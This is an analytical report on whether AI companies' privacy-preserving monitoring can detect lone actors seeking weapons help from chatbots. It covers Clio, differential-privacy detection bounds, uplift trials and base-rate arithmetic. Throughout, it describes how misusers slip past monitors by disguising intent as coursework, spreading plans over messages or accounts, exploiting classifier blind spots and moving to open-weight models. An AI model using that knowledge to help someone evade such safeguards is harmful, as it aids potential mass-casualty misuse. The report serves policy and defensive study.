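# Can privacy-preserving monitoring catch rare attempts at catastrophic AI misuse?

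## What is being monitored, and what the dispute is about

When someone asks an AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude a question, the answer comes from servers run by a company. The company can therefore see how people use its system, which the publisher of a chemistry textbook could never do with its readers. AI companies monitor conversations for fraud, hacking, propaganda and catastrophic misuse, which is the deliberate use of an AI system to help cause mass casualties, chiefly with biological or chemical weapons. But the conversations also contain people's illnesses, quarrels and trade secrets, so the companies have built monitoring methods that keep most of this from their own staff. The dispute is over whether such methods could find one determined person who wants help with a weapon.

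Monitoring is one of several safeguards. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they filter inputs and outputs. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, a survey of these techniques for policymakers, Clifford distinguishes monitoring from the others because it lets a company respond to a first attempt by restricting what that user can do next. He writes that companies can report on high-level patterns of misuse without staff looking at any individual's data. But such reports are poorly suited to finding a single case of misuse, which he says could be catastrophic if models become powerful enough.

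### The two arguments

The critic of privacy-preserving monitoring begins with the isolated actor, a person or very small group planning alone, with no network whose traffic would form a pattern. Aggregate analysis reports only patterns that many users share. Its designers enforce this with an aggregation threshold, the minimum number of users or conversations that a pattern must cover before anyone sees it. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) uses such a threshold to hide topics specific to individuals, which would include one person's interest in a nerve agent. The critic argues that better engineering would not help, because the threshold is designed to hide such topics.

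Software that judges each message separately has no such blind spot, but the critic objects to it too. Much knowledge in biology is dual use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends, so content alone does not reveal intent. People with something to hide can also spread a plan over several messages. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), a study of misuse spread over many accounts, observes that the harm rarely sits in a single request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) likewise acknowledges that harmful intentions often become clear only when several interactions are viewed together. The critic concludes that somebody has to examine a person's conversations together, and that a human eventually has to read them, because one miss could kill thousands of people.

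The defender can accept nearly all of this and still question what human review would add. A planner who is careful enough to get past software will also be careful with human readers. If he presents his project as coursework, an employee who opens the conversation will see only coursework. Reviewers at a large company cannot read everything, so software selects what they see, and a plot that the software misses never reaches them. The planner can also leave. de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, an essay on how American law might treat such monitoring, points out that malicious users can migrate to another model after a ban, or spread their work over several from the start. Moving from a monitored service to an unmonitored one is called displacement, and it is easy if an open-weight model will do, since anyone can download one and run it privately. The users who stay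 lose privacy, and de Mello Barreto notes that AI conversations, unlike bank records, can directly expose intimate thoughts and personal relationships.

The critic pictures an isolated actor who leaves traces that a reader would recognise but a statistical summary would not show, while the defender pictures one who leaves no traces that anyone would recognise. Both kinds of actor could exist, and how many there are of each is an empirical question.

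The word "privacy" tends to hide a second disagreement, about whether employees need to read the conversations that software links together. If monitors do better when they look across a person's whole history, that is a reason to link conversations, which software can do without any employee seeing the text. It is a reason for human reading only if people notice things in the linked material that software misses.

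### Degrees of exposure

It helps to put the options in order, from the one that exposes users least to the one that exposes them most:

1. *No monitoring.* The company never receives the conversation, or receives it and checks nothing.
2. *Aggregate analysis.* Software summarises conversations, and staff see only patterns above the aggregation threshold.
3. *Automated reading that only blocks.* A classifier, which is a model that scores a message or conversation for a given kind of harm, stops a dangerous answer. Nothing further happens to the user.
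4. *Automated reading that links.* Software combines flags or conversations across time and accounts, and the company may ban or report a user on the result.
5. *Human review of what software flags.* An employee or investigator reads an identifiable user's conversation.
6. *Human search at will.* Staff can look up anyone's conversations, with no flag to justify it.

Nobody monitors an open-weight model on a private machine, whatever policies its developer has written. Zero data retention, by contrast, still allows some monitoring, even though the provider keeps no copy of prompts and answers once it has served a request. OpenAI's existing safety systems check each interaction for customers with zero data retention, but they can't compare one interaction with the next.

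Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company's "constitutional classifiers" monitor inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of harmful information. Blocking can deny a person help without identifying him, and he may reword his request and try again the next day. To catch him, a monitor has to keep a record of his attempts and link them to one another.

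OpenAI previewed a linking system called Private Safety Processing in August 2026. Software looks for patterns across related interactions, and OpenAI's staff receive only a signal giving the type and severity of the activity. The business customer gets the full alert and can investigate on its own systems, so someone may still read the text, though not at OpenAI. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* groups related conversations from many accounts, and once a group reaches a critical threshold, a language model reasons over the whole group. Here the threshold triggers a closer look by software, and the conversations counted toward it may all come from one person.

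Human review needs stored text. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days of retention for its most capable models, even for organisations that previously had zero data retention. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored conversations by default, but a small set of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled path (for example after an automated flag), and a tamper-proof log records every access. Anthropic later dropped the requirement after business customers objected, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. OpenAI states in its developer documentation that it may withdraw zero data retention from a specific customer, with notice, where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, and that staff may then read what its classifiers flag.

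Anthropic's rules for these models do not let people search conversations at will. This limit is less strict than it seems, because an investigation can begin without a flag. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and open sources as starting points, alongside the company's own detection tools. An outside tip can lead investigators to someone no classifier noticed, without anyone opening the conversations of people not under suspicion.

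The labels used in this debate can be confusing, because a system described as protecting privacy may still read users' conversations. Anthropic calls Clio privacy-preserving, but its software must read each conversation to summarise it, and authorised safety staff can trace a suspicious pattern to individual accounts. OpenAI presents Private Safety Processing as a way to keep a privacy promise, but the system examines content across many interactions. An opponent could accurately call either system "content-reading".

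From here on, "privacy-preserving" means that no person at the company reads an identifiable user's conversation. This includes aggregate analysis and automated reading, whether it blocks or links. If staff trace a pattern to a user's account and open it, that step counts as human review. The term "content-reading" is too broad to be useful, because software reads content in nearly every arrangement on the list. The definition of "privacy-preserving" is generous to the companies, because users can lose their accounts over something no person has looked at, and may not feel that their privacy was preserved.

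### Kinds of misuser

People who ask an AI system about weapons differ a good deal, and a monitor that catches one sort can be useless against another.

Curious users ask how a nerve agent works after seeing a film or a news story, and mean no harm. They are not strictly misusers, but they matter because there are so many of them. The base rate of catastrophic misuse, meaning the share of all users who attempt it, must be tiny. Engineers judge a monitor by its sensitivity (the share of real misusers it flags) and its false positive rate (the share of innocent users it flags). The person who reviews the flagged users cares about precision, the share of them who are real misusers. When the base rate is tiny, precision can be very low even if the sensitivity and false positive rate look excellent.

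The impulsive attacker writes in anger and may well say what he wants to do. Automated reading should find him, and so would any employee who saw the text. Aggregate analysis would not, because he is one person active on one evening. The difficulty is speed, since a flag left in a queue for a week may be reviewed too late. But a biological weapon takes sustained work, and impulsive people are poorly suited to it.

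The argument is mainly about the isolated planner. He has months, may know enough biology to ask the questions a student would ask, and has a reason to be discreet. Blocking slows him down. Linking could expose him if he keeps coming back, and human review could help if he lets slip a remark that only a person would find odd. The two sides disagree about how discreet such people are in practice.

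A state-supported scientist has a laboratory, colleagues and a genuine research record, which make a dangerous project look ordinary. Investigators who read what such a user writes may still be unable to tell what the user intends. In 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts of biology researchers for disguising the purpose of their work but remained uncertain of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. A company may learn more about this group from users' identities than from their text.

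### How much help the models give

All of this matters more if AI systems make a weapon easier to build. Uplift is the added ability to do harm that a person gains from an AI system beyond what other sources give. The evidence on uplift is mixed, and most of the good evidence is old by the standards of the field.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest laboratory test. The study randomly assigned 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience to two groups. One group had only the internet, and the other also had the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory, without instruction, on harmless tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The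 main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This negative result does not rule out a moderate effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI did get further through the intermediate steps. In a pooled analysis devised after seeing the data, the team estimated a gain of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a huge effect on novices' lab work, but a doubling remains possible. It also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as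 a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

A few weeks before that trial appeared, the research institute RAND had published the opposite assessment. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute the assumption that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and cannot easily put into words. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also held dialogues with three models from 2024 and report that all three gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. The dialogues did not test whether a novice could succeed with that guidance. In the laboratory trial, participants had trouble getting correct answers out of better models than those three, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single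 AI system.

Written and computer-based tests give much stronger evidence of uplift than the laboratory trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study of computer-based tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with the internet alone. Model age can't explain the gap. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4 for the computer-based study, and these are of the same generation as the models in the laboratory trial. The difference seems to come from the physical laboratory work. Anthropic found a similar difference. It gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who had Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet. An earlier laboratory pilot at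 Anthropic, with eight participants and basic protocols, showed no uplift.

For models released in 2026, the evidence is mostly the developers' own claims. Anthropic described its Mythos 5 as a substantial increase in capability, some of which could be used maliciously, and gave this as its reason for the retention rule. Reflection concluded in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its model Beam gives novices no material uplift. In its trial, ten participants planned with Beam and ten with a rival model, Kimi K3, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so the comparison can show at most whether Beam helps more than Kimi K3, and can't show that neither helps. Reflection's laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

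A monitor that links a user's prompts would have more to work with during bench work than during planning. Participants with AI in the laboratory trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 over the 37 sessions that a typical participant attended. They had no reason to hide anything, and a real attacker might write far less, but someone who relied on a model through months of laboratory work would still leave many prompts to link. The measured gains are largest in planning, and two days were enough for planning in Anthropic's trial. The review adds that people with basic university training may gain more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Someone with that training would leave few prompts while planning, and those prompts would read like an ordinary biology student's.

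## What differential privacy and aggregation thresholds rule out

Aggregate analysis exposes users less than the other monitoring methods on the list. One version uses differential privacy, which guarantees that one person's data can change the probability of any output only by a small, stated factor. This makes it possible to prove how little the analysis would reveal about a lone planner. Clio hides individuals by simpler means and offers no such guarantee, but the proof is still the best place to start because it applies to any monitor that protects all its users equally, however sophisticated its software.

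### The detection bound

Call the monitor M. It takes a dataset D, here everything that all users have written, and produces an output that is partly random, because its designers add noise. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set of possible outputs E,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

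The number ε (epsilon) controls how much one record can affect the results. *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2016) calls e^ε the "risk multiplier", because using a person's data can make any outcome she fears at most e^ε times as likely. The number δ (delta) is an extra probability added to that limit, and designers keep it close to zero.

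To turn this into a statement about detection, let one record be everything that one user has written. Let D contain a misuser, and let D′ be the same dataset with an innocent user in his place. Let E be every output in which the monitor raises the alarm. Then the chance of an alarm with the misuser present is at most e^ε times the chance of an alarm with the innocent user there instead, plus δ. But an alarm over an innocent user is a false alarm, and the company has to keep those rare. With δ near zero, the most that detection can reach is:

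| ε | Risk multiplier | Detection limit if false alarms are 1 in 10,000 | Detection limit if false alarms are 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 148 | 1.5% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 22,026 | none (the formula gives 220%) | 2.2% |

At ε = 10 and a false-alarm chance of 1 in 10,000, the bound no longer limits detection, but the guarantee provides almost no privacy, since an outcome that an innocent user fears could become 22,000 times likelier because of what she wrote. Catching the misuser even half the time at that false-alarm rate requires an ε of at least 8.5, which still lets such an outcome become about 5,000 times likelier. A large δ would also allow detection, but the guarantee could then fail completely with probability δ.

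Running the monitor more often does not avoid this limit, because the ε values add up when a company publishes several outputs from the same data. Weekly reports at ε = 0.1 each reach a total of 5.2 in a year, and the bound then applies to all of that year's reports and false alarms.

The 0.03% limit doesn't depend on how the monitor works. Even a perfect judge of human intentions would be subject to it if it had to publish its verdicts under this guarantee at ε = 1. *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) describes outlier detection and privacy protection as "intrinsically conflicting tasks" and offers private ways to count outliers instead of reporting them. A company might learn from a count that something unusual is happening, but one more outlier can barely change the count.

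### One conversation, one user, one network

The strength of the guarantee depends on what designers count as a record. Suppose a record is a single conversation and a planner has had 20 of them. Replacing his data with an innocent user's then takes 20 swaps, one for each conversation. Each swap can multiply the chance of an alarm by up to e^ε (ignoring δ), so 20 swaps can multiply it by up to e^(20ε). At ε = 0.5 that is e^10, and the bound for the whole user is no more useful than the one in the last row of the table. Protecting single conversations therefore doesn't rule out finding a planner who returns repeatedly, but it doesn't provide a way to find him either. Innocent users who return repeatedly lose the same protection.

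The same reasoning applies across accounts. If a monitor protects each user at a very strict ε = 0.01, the combined limit for a network of 1,000 accounts is still e^10. A company can therefore promise strong privacy to every user and still reliably detect a spam operation, because the operation consists of many accounts doing similar things. For an isolated actor with one account, the limit is only e^0.01. Splitting his plan over five accounts raises it to e^0.05, which helps the monitor a little, but only if the pieces look alike.

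An aggregation threshold has a similar effect by cruder means, since a topic that only one person discusses can never reach it. A fixed threshold isn't differentially private, though, because adding a single account can make a whole pattern appear, as the fiftieth account can when the threshold is 50. Apple's 2021 plan to scan photos also had a threshold, but it counted matches within one person's account rather than across accounts.

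### How Clio works

Clio starts with a sample of conversations. A small model reads each one and extracts "facets", such as the language, the number of turns, and a summary of at most two sentences describing what the user wanted. It is instructed to leave out names, places and other identifying details but to be specific about anything harmful. One example answer in the prompt records that a user asked how to make anthrax and that the system refused.

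Software then converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and groups the summaries into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm. A larger model reads 50 summaries from each cluster, along with 50 from just outside it, and writes a title and description for the cluster. Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. Another model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that contain private information. Analysts browse the remaining clusters as a map or a hierarchy.

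The software accurately records a single request for help with anthrax at the first stage, and k-means then assigns it to a cluster. If the cluster is tiny, the size rule removes it. If the request lands in a big cluster about microbiology, the cluster survives, but its title won't mention anthrax because the model is instructed to describe most of the summaries, not just one or two.

The critic's complaint about the threshold is partly misplaced, because Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit when it runs Clio for safety purposes. A lone request can still be missed if Clio groups it into a large cluster. Anthropic says Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse because it only identifies patterns across many conversations.

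Filtering conversations by topic first can partly get around this limit. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had a model pick out conversations related to American politics and then ran Clio on those. A company could do the same with pathogens, and if the filter were narrow enough, one strange conversation might stand out among the few that remained. But the filter would have found that conversation by processing each one separately, and Clio would only have organized the results.

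### What Clio got right, and what it caught

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 known categories. Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time, against 5% for random guessing. On a second synthetic set, about harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. Human raters checked summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The inaccurate ones usually left something out of a long conversation that covered several topics, although the model tended to keep the more harmful requests.

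The privacy tests used an automated auditor, which scored 98% on a test set Anthropic built for it. The auditor found private information in about 10% of 5,000 raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the cluster descriptions.

These are good results for sorting common topics. The synthetic categories held nearly a thousand conversations each on average, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about a topic with only one conversation. The models Anthropic used in 2024 are also several generations old. Newer ones would presumably write better summaries, but a cluster title that describes most of its conversations would still leave out the exception.

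The enforcement cases are consistent with this. Clio found a large cluster of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, and the operation was detectable only because the accounts were coordinated. Clio also found a group of accounts that used one elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and several accounts that were reselling access to Claude. In each case, a small number of authorised staff reviewed the cluster before Anthropic removed the accounts. In the election runs, most of what Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign material. None of the cases involved an isolated weapon planner, which is what one would expect whether or not there were any.

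### What a formal guarantee costs

Clio's privacy depends on a language model following instructions such as "leave out proper nouns". In *URANIA*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google Research (2025) object that nobody can be sure the next model will follow such instructions equally well. They built a similar pipeline with a differential privacy guarantee that holds whatever the language model does.

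The danger in any such pipeline is that a model which has read a conversation might repeat part of it. Urania deals with this by keeping the conversations away from the model that writes the final summaries:

1. A noisy version of k-means computes the centres of the clusters, and each conversation goes to the nearest centre.
2. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that fall below a threshold.
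3. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five relevant keywords from a fixed list of about 200.
4. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
5. A model writes a summary from those keywords alone.

Each noisy stage uses up some ε, and the total is the sum.

Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared it with their own simplified copy of Clio, since Anthropic has not released Clio's code. They measured how many of the copy's topics Urania recovered. The score was 0.907 with the noise switched off, 0.723 at the loosest privacy setting, and 0.078 at the strictest, where the number of clusters had dropped from about 3,700 to 300. An AI judge preferred Urania's summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but this is weak evidence of their quality because both systems averaged less than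 1.4 out of 5 when the judge graded summaries separately.

The ε values are more troubling than the scores. Summed over all stages, including the one that builds the keyword list, ε is about 17 for the loosest setting and 5 for the strictest. A total of 17 is far too high for a meaningful worst-case guarantee, although the noise does provide some protection, since Urania held up better than the copy of Clio in a practical test of privacy. The strictest setting still allows a multiplier of 148, and it loses more than nine-tenths of the topics. These guarantees cover only single conversations. Liu and colleagues leave the protection of whole users as an open problem, and it would presumably reduce the output's usefulness further.

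They also suspect that the noisy clustering systematically drops certain types of conversation, though their tests can't show which. Rare topics are probably among them, because a rare topic needs its own cluster and a word on a list of 200, and the methods that build the private lists favour words that appear in many conversations.

### Aggregates as a check on classifiers

A defender of aggregate analysis can reply that the analysis is meant to find where the software that reads each message makes mistakes, not to catch the planner directly.

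Anthropic had a model rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, from 1 to 5. It then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations that its safety classifiers had flagged. The two agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.71), but the classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation of it. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of role-play with "sensitive themes". They also flagged harmless content, including job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

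This could help against an isolated actor. Suppose a classifier for biological weapons tends to miss questions in one language, or questions that pretend to be part of a novel. Many harmless users will write in that language or ask for that kind of novel, and together they form a cluster large enough to reveal the gap. Once engineers close it, the classifier is more likely to catch the one person who relies on the same gap to do harm, even if the aggregate leaves him out.

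The method has two limits. Anthropic treated the model's rating as correct, so a conversation that both the model and the classifier misrate will not show up as a disagreement. A trick that only one person has discovered will not form a cluster. The method should work well against weaknesses that many users stumble on, but badly against a planner who devises a new trick.

### Protecting only the innocent

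The detection bound depends on giving the misuser the same protection as the innocent person who might have been in his place. Kearns and colleagues question whether he should have it. In their model, a population consists of targets (such as terrorists or people with an infectious disease) and protected people. The private data are the links between people in a social network. An agency has access to the network but doesn't know who is a target. It can find out whether someone is a target by investigating them, but investigations are expensive and its budget is limited.

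Their variant, protected differential privacy, changes the definition of neighbours. Two networks are neighbours only if they contain the same targets and differ in the links of one protected person. A dataset with a misuser and a dataset with an innocent user in his place are no longer neighbours, so the inequality that produced the bound doesn't apply. The agency may learn anything about the targets and publish their names, but it is allowed to reveal very little about whom a protected person knows.

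The search starts from one known target. The algorithm investigates that person's contacts, then the contacts of any targets it finds, and continues until it has examined everyone linked to the group. This stage needs no noise, because the algorithm outputs only targets and will find every member of the group in any order. To find another group, it scores every remaining person for closeness to the known targets, adds random noise to the scores, and investigates people from the highest score down until it finds a new target. If each such search adds ε to the privacy loss, the total for finding k separate groups is (k − 1)ε, however many people the agency investigates.

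Kearns and colleagues tested this on a network of 235,710 film actors, linked if they had appeared in a film together, and on a larger network of scientific co-authors. Neither network contains known terrorists, so the researchers used a random process to mark some people as targets. When most targets belonged to one large group, the private algorithm found nearly as many as an ordinary search, with a risk multiplier of about 1.17. When the targets were in groups of more even size, the gap between the two algorithms was wider. When the targets were in many small groups, both algorithms used most of their budgets on innocent people and found few targets. The multiplier stayed below 2 in every case.

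An isolated actor has no links to other targets for the first stage of the search to follow, and there is no reason to expect him to be close to any of them in the second. He is therefore harder to find than the targets in even the worst case in the experiments. This has little to do with privacy, because the ordinary search also does badly in that case. A company could try using similarity between conversations instead of social links, but Kearns and colleagues don't test anything like this.

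The larger difficulty is that the model assumes an investigation always gives the right answer and that nobody else notices it. A blood test for an infection comes reasonably close to this, but an inquiry into why someone wants to know about a pathogen does not. Anthropic banned the biology researchers mentioned earlier and still could not tell what they intended. Kearns and colleagues also leave open the case where a person counts as a target because of his private data. This is the normal case for a chatbot monitor, since the conversations are both the data to protect and most of the evidence.

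*Using Noisy Binary Search for Differentially Private Anomaly Detection* (Bittner, Sarwate and Wright, 2018) describes a related search that doesn't use a network. Its privacy guarantee covers everyone except the anomalous person. The method borrows from group testing, an idea from the Second World War for screening American draftees for syphilis by pooling their blood. Everyone has an anomaly score, but the searcher can ask only about groups. The searcher splits the population in half and receives the highest score in each half, with noise added to both. The searcher then becomes more suspicious of everyone in the half that seems to contain the anomaly, splits the population again into two groups with about equal total suspicion, and repeats the process.

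With exact answers, this search would find one person in a million in about 20 questions. With noisy answers, each question adds to the total privacy loss, ε. To keep the total at 2 over 20 questions, each question gets 0.1, and the typical noise is then ten times the highest score any innocent person can have. So few questions would be enough only if the misuser's score were far higher than everyone else's. Bittner and colleagues assume exactly one anomaly and a known gap between its score and the rest, but someone planning misuse who writes like a student leaves no such gap.

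### Who sees the input, and what the output reveals

Kearns and colleagues distinguish informational privacy from intrusion. Informational privacy concerns what someone can work out about a person from the output of an analysis. Intrusion is the act of looking into that person's affairs. They point out that an agency could satisfy their guarantee perfectly, with ε = 0, by investigating every person and publishing a list of the guilty. No innocent person's contacts would leak, because the agency would never have used the network, but everyone would have gone through a background check.

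Differential privacy limits what a monitor's output reveals, but not who reads the conversations along the way. The definition of "privacy-preserving" in this report restricts who reads the conversations and allows the output to be as specific as an account number. Software that reads everything in secret and releases one name would satisfy this definition but violate any serious form of user-level differential privacy. The detection bound therefore rules out a monitor whose output protects every user equally, but not automated reading that flags individuals, including systems designed to release only a narrow signal.

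The model of Kearns and colleagues guarantees that an innocent person never appears on the list, because it assumes that the investigation never makes a mistake. Systems that rely on a classifier lose this guarantee. When the classifier wrongly flags an innocent user, somebody learns that this user wrote something that looked like part of a weapons plot.

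## The arithmetic of searching for very rare people

The base rate, sensitivity and false positive rate determine a monitor's precision. This relationship limits every method of monitoring.

### From base rate to precision

Call the base rate b, the sensitivity s and the false positive rate f. Of all the users checked, a fraction b × s are misusers whom the monitor flags, and a fraction (1 − b) × f are innocent people whom it also flags. Precision is the first fraction divided by the sum of the two:

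precision = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Nobody knows how many of them are seriously seeking help with a weapon of mass casualties. A monitor with a sensitivity of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would be very good for a judgement about intentions. If there were 100 weapon-seekers, it would flag 99 of them and about 1.2 million innocent users, so roughly one flag in 12,000 would be right.

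Lowering the false positive rate would help far more than raising sensitivity, since even perfect sensitivity would find only one more person. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 12 million, the assumed share of weapon-seekers among all users.

The same monitor's flags would be right much more often in a group with a higher share of misusers. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is a misuser by s/f, here 990. Among all users, the odds start at 1 to 12 million and rise to about 1 to 12,000. If the company instead checked only people whom relatives or police had reported, and one in 100 of them were a real weapon-seeker, a flag would be right about 91% of the time.

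These figures count each user once a week. If the 0.1% applied to each message, and innocent users sent 50 messages a week, nearly 5% of them, or almost 60 million people, would be flagged at least once. That calculation assumes that errors on different messages are independent, which is unrealistic. In *Information Awareness*, Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003) found the same assumption in a warning from the Association for Computing Machinery, a computer scientists' society, that monthly screening of all Americans could wrongly identify 3 million people a year. They replied that a classifier's errors in different months were unlikely to be independent, so the total might be up to ten times too high. Fewer innocent people are flagged than these calculations suggest, but a toxicologist who is flagged this week will probably be flagged next week too.

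### A second stage, and the same mistake twice

The obvious remedy is to check the flagged users again. Suppose a second monitor of the same quality examines only those 1.2 million people, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's. It would flag 98 of the weapon-seekers and about 1,200 innocent users, raising precision to nearly 8%, or one real case in 13 flags. A third such stage would leave 97 weapon-seekers and about one innocent person, which is unrealistically accurate.

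The trouble is the assumption of independence. The first monitor's false alarms are not a random sample of users. They are virologists, pharmacy students and thriller writers, the very people whom a second monitor would also find hardest to tell from a planner. The result depends heavily on how many of the first monitor's false alarms the second one repeats:

| Share of false alarms repeated | Innocent users still flagged | Real cases among the flags |
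|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent mistakes) | 1,200 | 1 in 13 |
| 1% | 12,000 | 1 in 120 |
| 10% | 120,000 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 100% (identical mistakes) | 1.2 million | 1 in 12,000 |

A second stage that clears 90% of the innocent people sounds effective, yet it leaves 120,000 of them under suspicion.

There is some evidence that such mistakes have a common cause. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) examines a classifier for hazardous proteins and describes three false alarms. One was a protein from tick saliva that is useful in blood-clotting research, and the other two came from disease-causing bacteria but also had legitimate scientific uses. The study attributes the classifier's misses to the same dual-use ambiguity. Three cases are limited evidence, but a second classifier given the same proteins would face the same ambiguity.

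A good second stage therefore needs new evidence. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, give a medical example. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it has a sensitivity of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. Testing 300 million people would find 297,000 patients and send nearly 3 million healthy people for a biopsy. They use the example to argue against mass screening, but it also shows that a biopsy is a useful follow-up because it examines tissue that the first test did not. For a chatbot user, the equivalent might be a check on his employer or his purchases. An employee who reads the conversation has only the text that the software already checked, although a biologist may notice something the software missed.

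Each extra stage also misses some real cases. If careful disguise cuts each stage's sensitivity to 50%, two independent stages find only 25 of the 100 weapon-seekers.

### The debate over mining data for terrorists

Security experts argued over this arithmetic in the years after the September 11, 2001 attacks. The Pentagon had begun a research programme called Total Information Awareness, which critics expected to search Americans' purchases, travel and communications for signs of terrorist plots. Congress ended the programme's funding in 2003, but similar projects continued elsewhere in government.

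The best-known calculations are by the security technologist Bruce Schneier. In *Data Mining for Terrorists* (2006), he imagined a system that checked a trillion events a year, such as emails and phone calls, of which ten were part of real plots. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would raise a billion false alarms for each plot. In *How to Not Catch Terrorists* (2007), he kept the error rates but counted a billion "possible plots", one of them real. That gave 10 million false alarms per plot, a hundredfold drop that came entirely from counting different things. Readers of the first article had objected that he was counting events when the aim was to find people. The objection is fair, since a number of false alarms means little unless its author states what is being counted, but either total would overwhelm the police.

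Schneier accepted that data mining works against credit card fraud. About 1% of American cards were stolen and misused each year, and at his assumed error rates that base rate would make about half the fraud alarms correct. Thieves also had recognisable spending habits, and a false alarm required only a phone call. Terrorist plots were rarer and had no comparably recognisable pattern, and checking a false alarm took more than a phone call.

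Jonas, a data scientist at IBM, and Harper, of the libertarian Cato Institute, added that terrorist attacks were too few and too varied for software to learn a pattern. Searching for unusual behaviour would be no better, since a terrorist could evade it by behaving normally. They preferred to start from known suspects. American authorities already suspected two of the September 11 hijackers, who had used their real names on driving licences and bank accounts. One was listed in the San Diego phone book. Shared addresses, phone numbers and payment cards connected them to others in the plot.

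Jonas and Harper also describe an experiment by Hank Asher, who owned a data company. After the attacks, he searched its records for people he thought might be terrorists, using criteria that included ethnicity and religion. His final list of 1,200 names included five of the hijackers, a precision of about 0.4%. That is about 50 times the precision of the single-stage chatbot monitor above, but Asher already knew what kind of people had carried out the attacks.

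The fullest reply came from Kim Taipale, who directed a research centre on technology and security. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale (2007) accepted that one pass over the population would produce mostly false alarms. In his example, a classifier that was right 99.9% of the time screened 300 million people, including 3,000 terrorists, and flagged 2,997 terrorists and 299,997 innocent people. But he said no sensible agency would act on one pass. It would start with a higher-risk group, screen it broadly, and apply more accurate and more intrusive checks only to those who remained. It could then follow links from confirmed terrorists to find accomplices whom an earlier stage had missed.

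The simulation by Jensen and colleagues supports part of this. They replaced a yes-or-no classifier with one that ranked people, used connections between records, and gathered more data only in later stages. Accuracy improved greatly, but they warned that their model was extremely simple and ignored many complications of real data.

As in the network search of Kearns and colleagues, links are little help in finding an isolated actor. Taipale assumed that attacks large enough to threaten national security, including those with chemical or biological weapons, would probably still require some coordination. That may no longer be true if one person with an AI system can do what used to take a group. The rest of the staged design still applies, but it can no longer correct its misses.

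Two of Taipale's other replies apply better to AI monitoring. He argued that software could learn from the preparations for terrorism, such as identity theft or acquiring weapons, which are much more common than attacks. An AI company likewise sees many more attempts to get round its safeguards than weapons plots, and can train classifiers on those attempts. He also pointed out that trying to avoid detection can itself attract attention. British forces in Northern Ireland, for example, would watch the side roads near a roadblock for people trying to avoid it. Similarly, a user who keeps changing his story to get an answer may stand out more than one who simply asks.

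Taipale thought the contrast between following leads and searching for patterns was exaggerated. Sharing a frequent-flyer account with a suspected terrorist is a strong lead, but an agency may have to screen all shared accounts to find it. This is a good point about how investigators use leads, but such a search still requires a first suspect, which a company looking for an unknown planner doesn't have.

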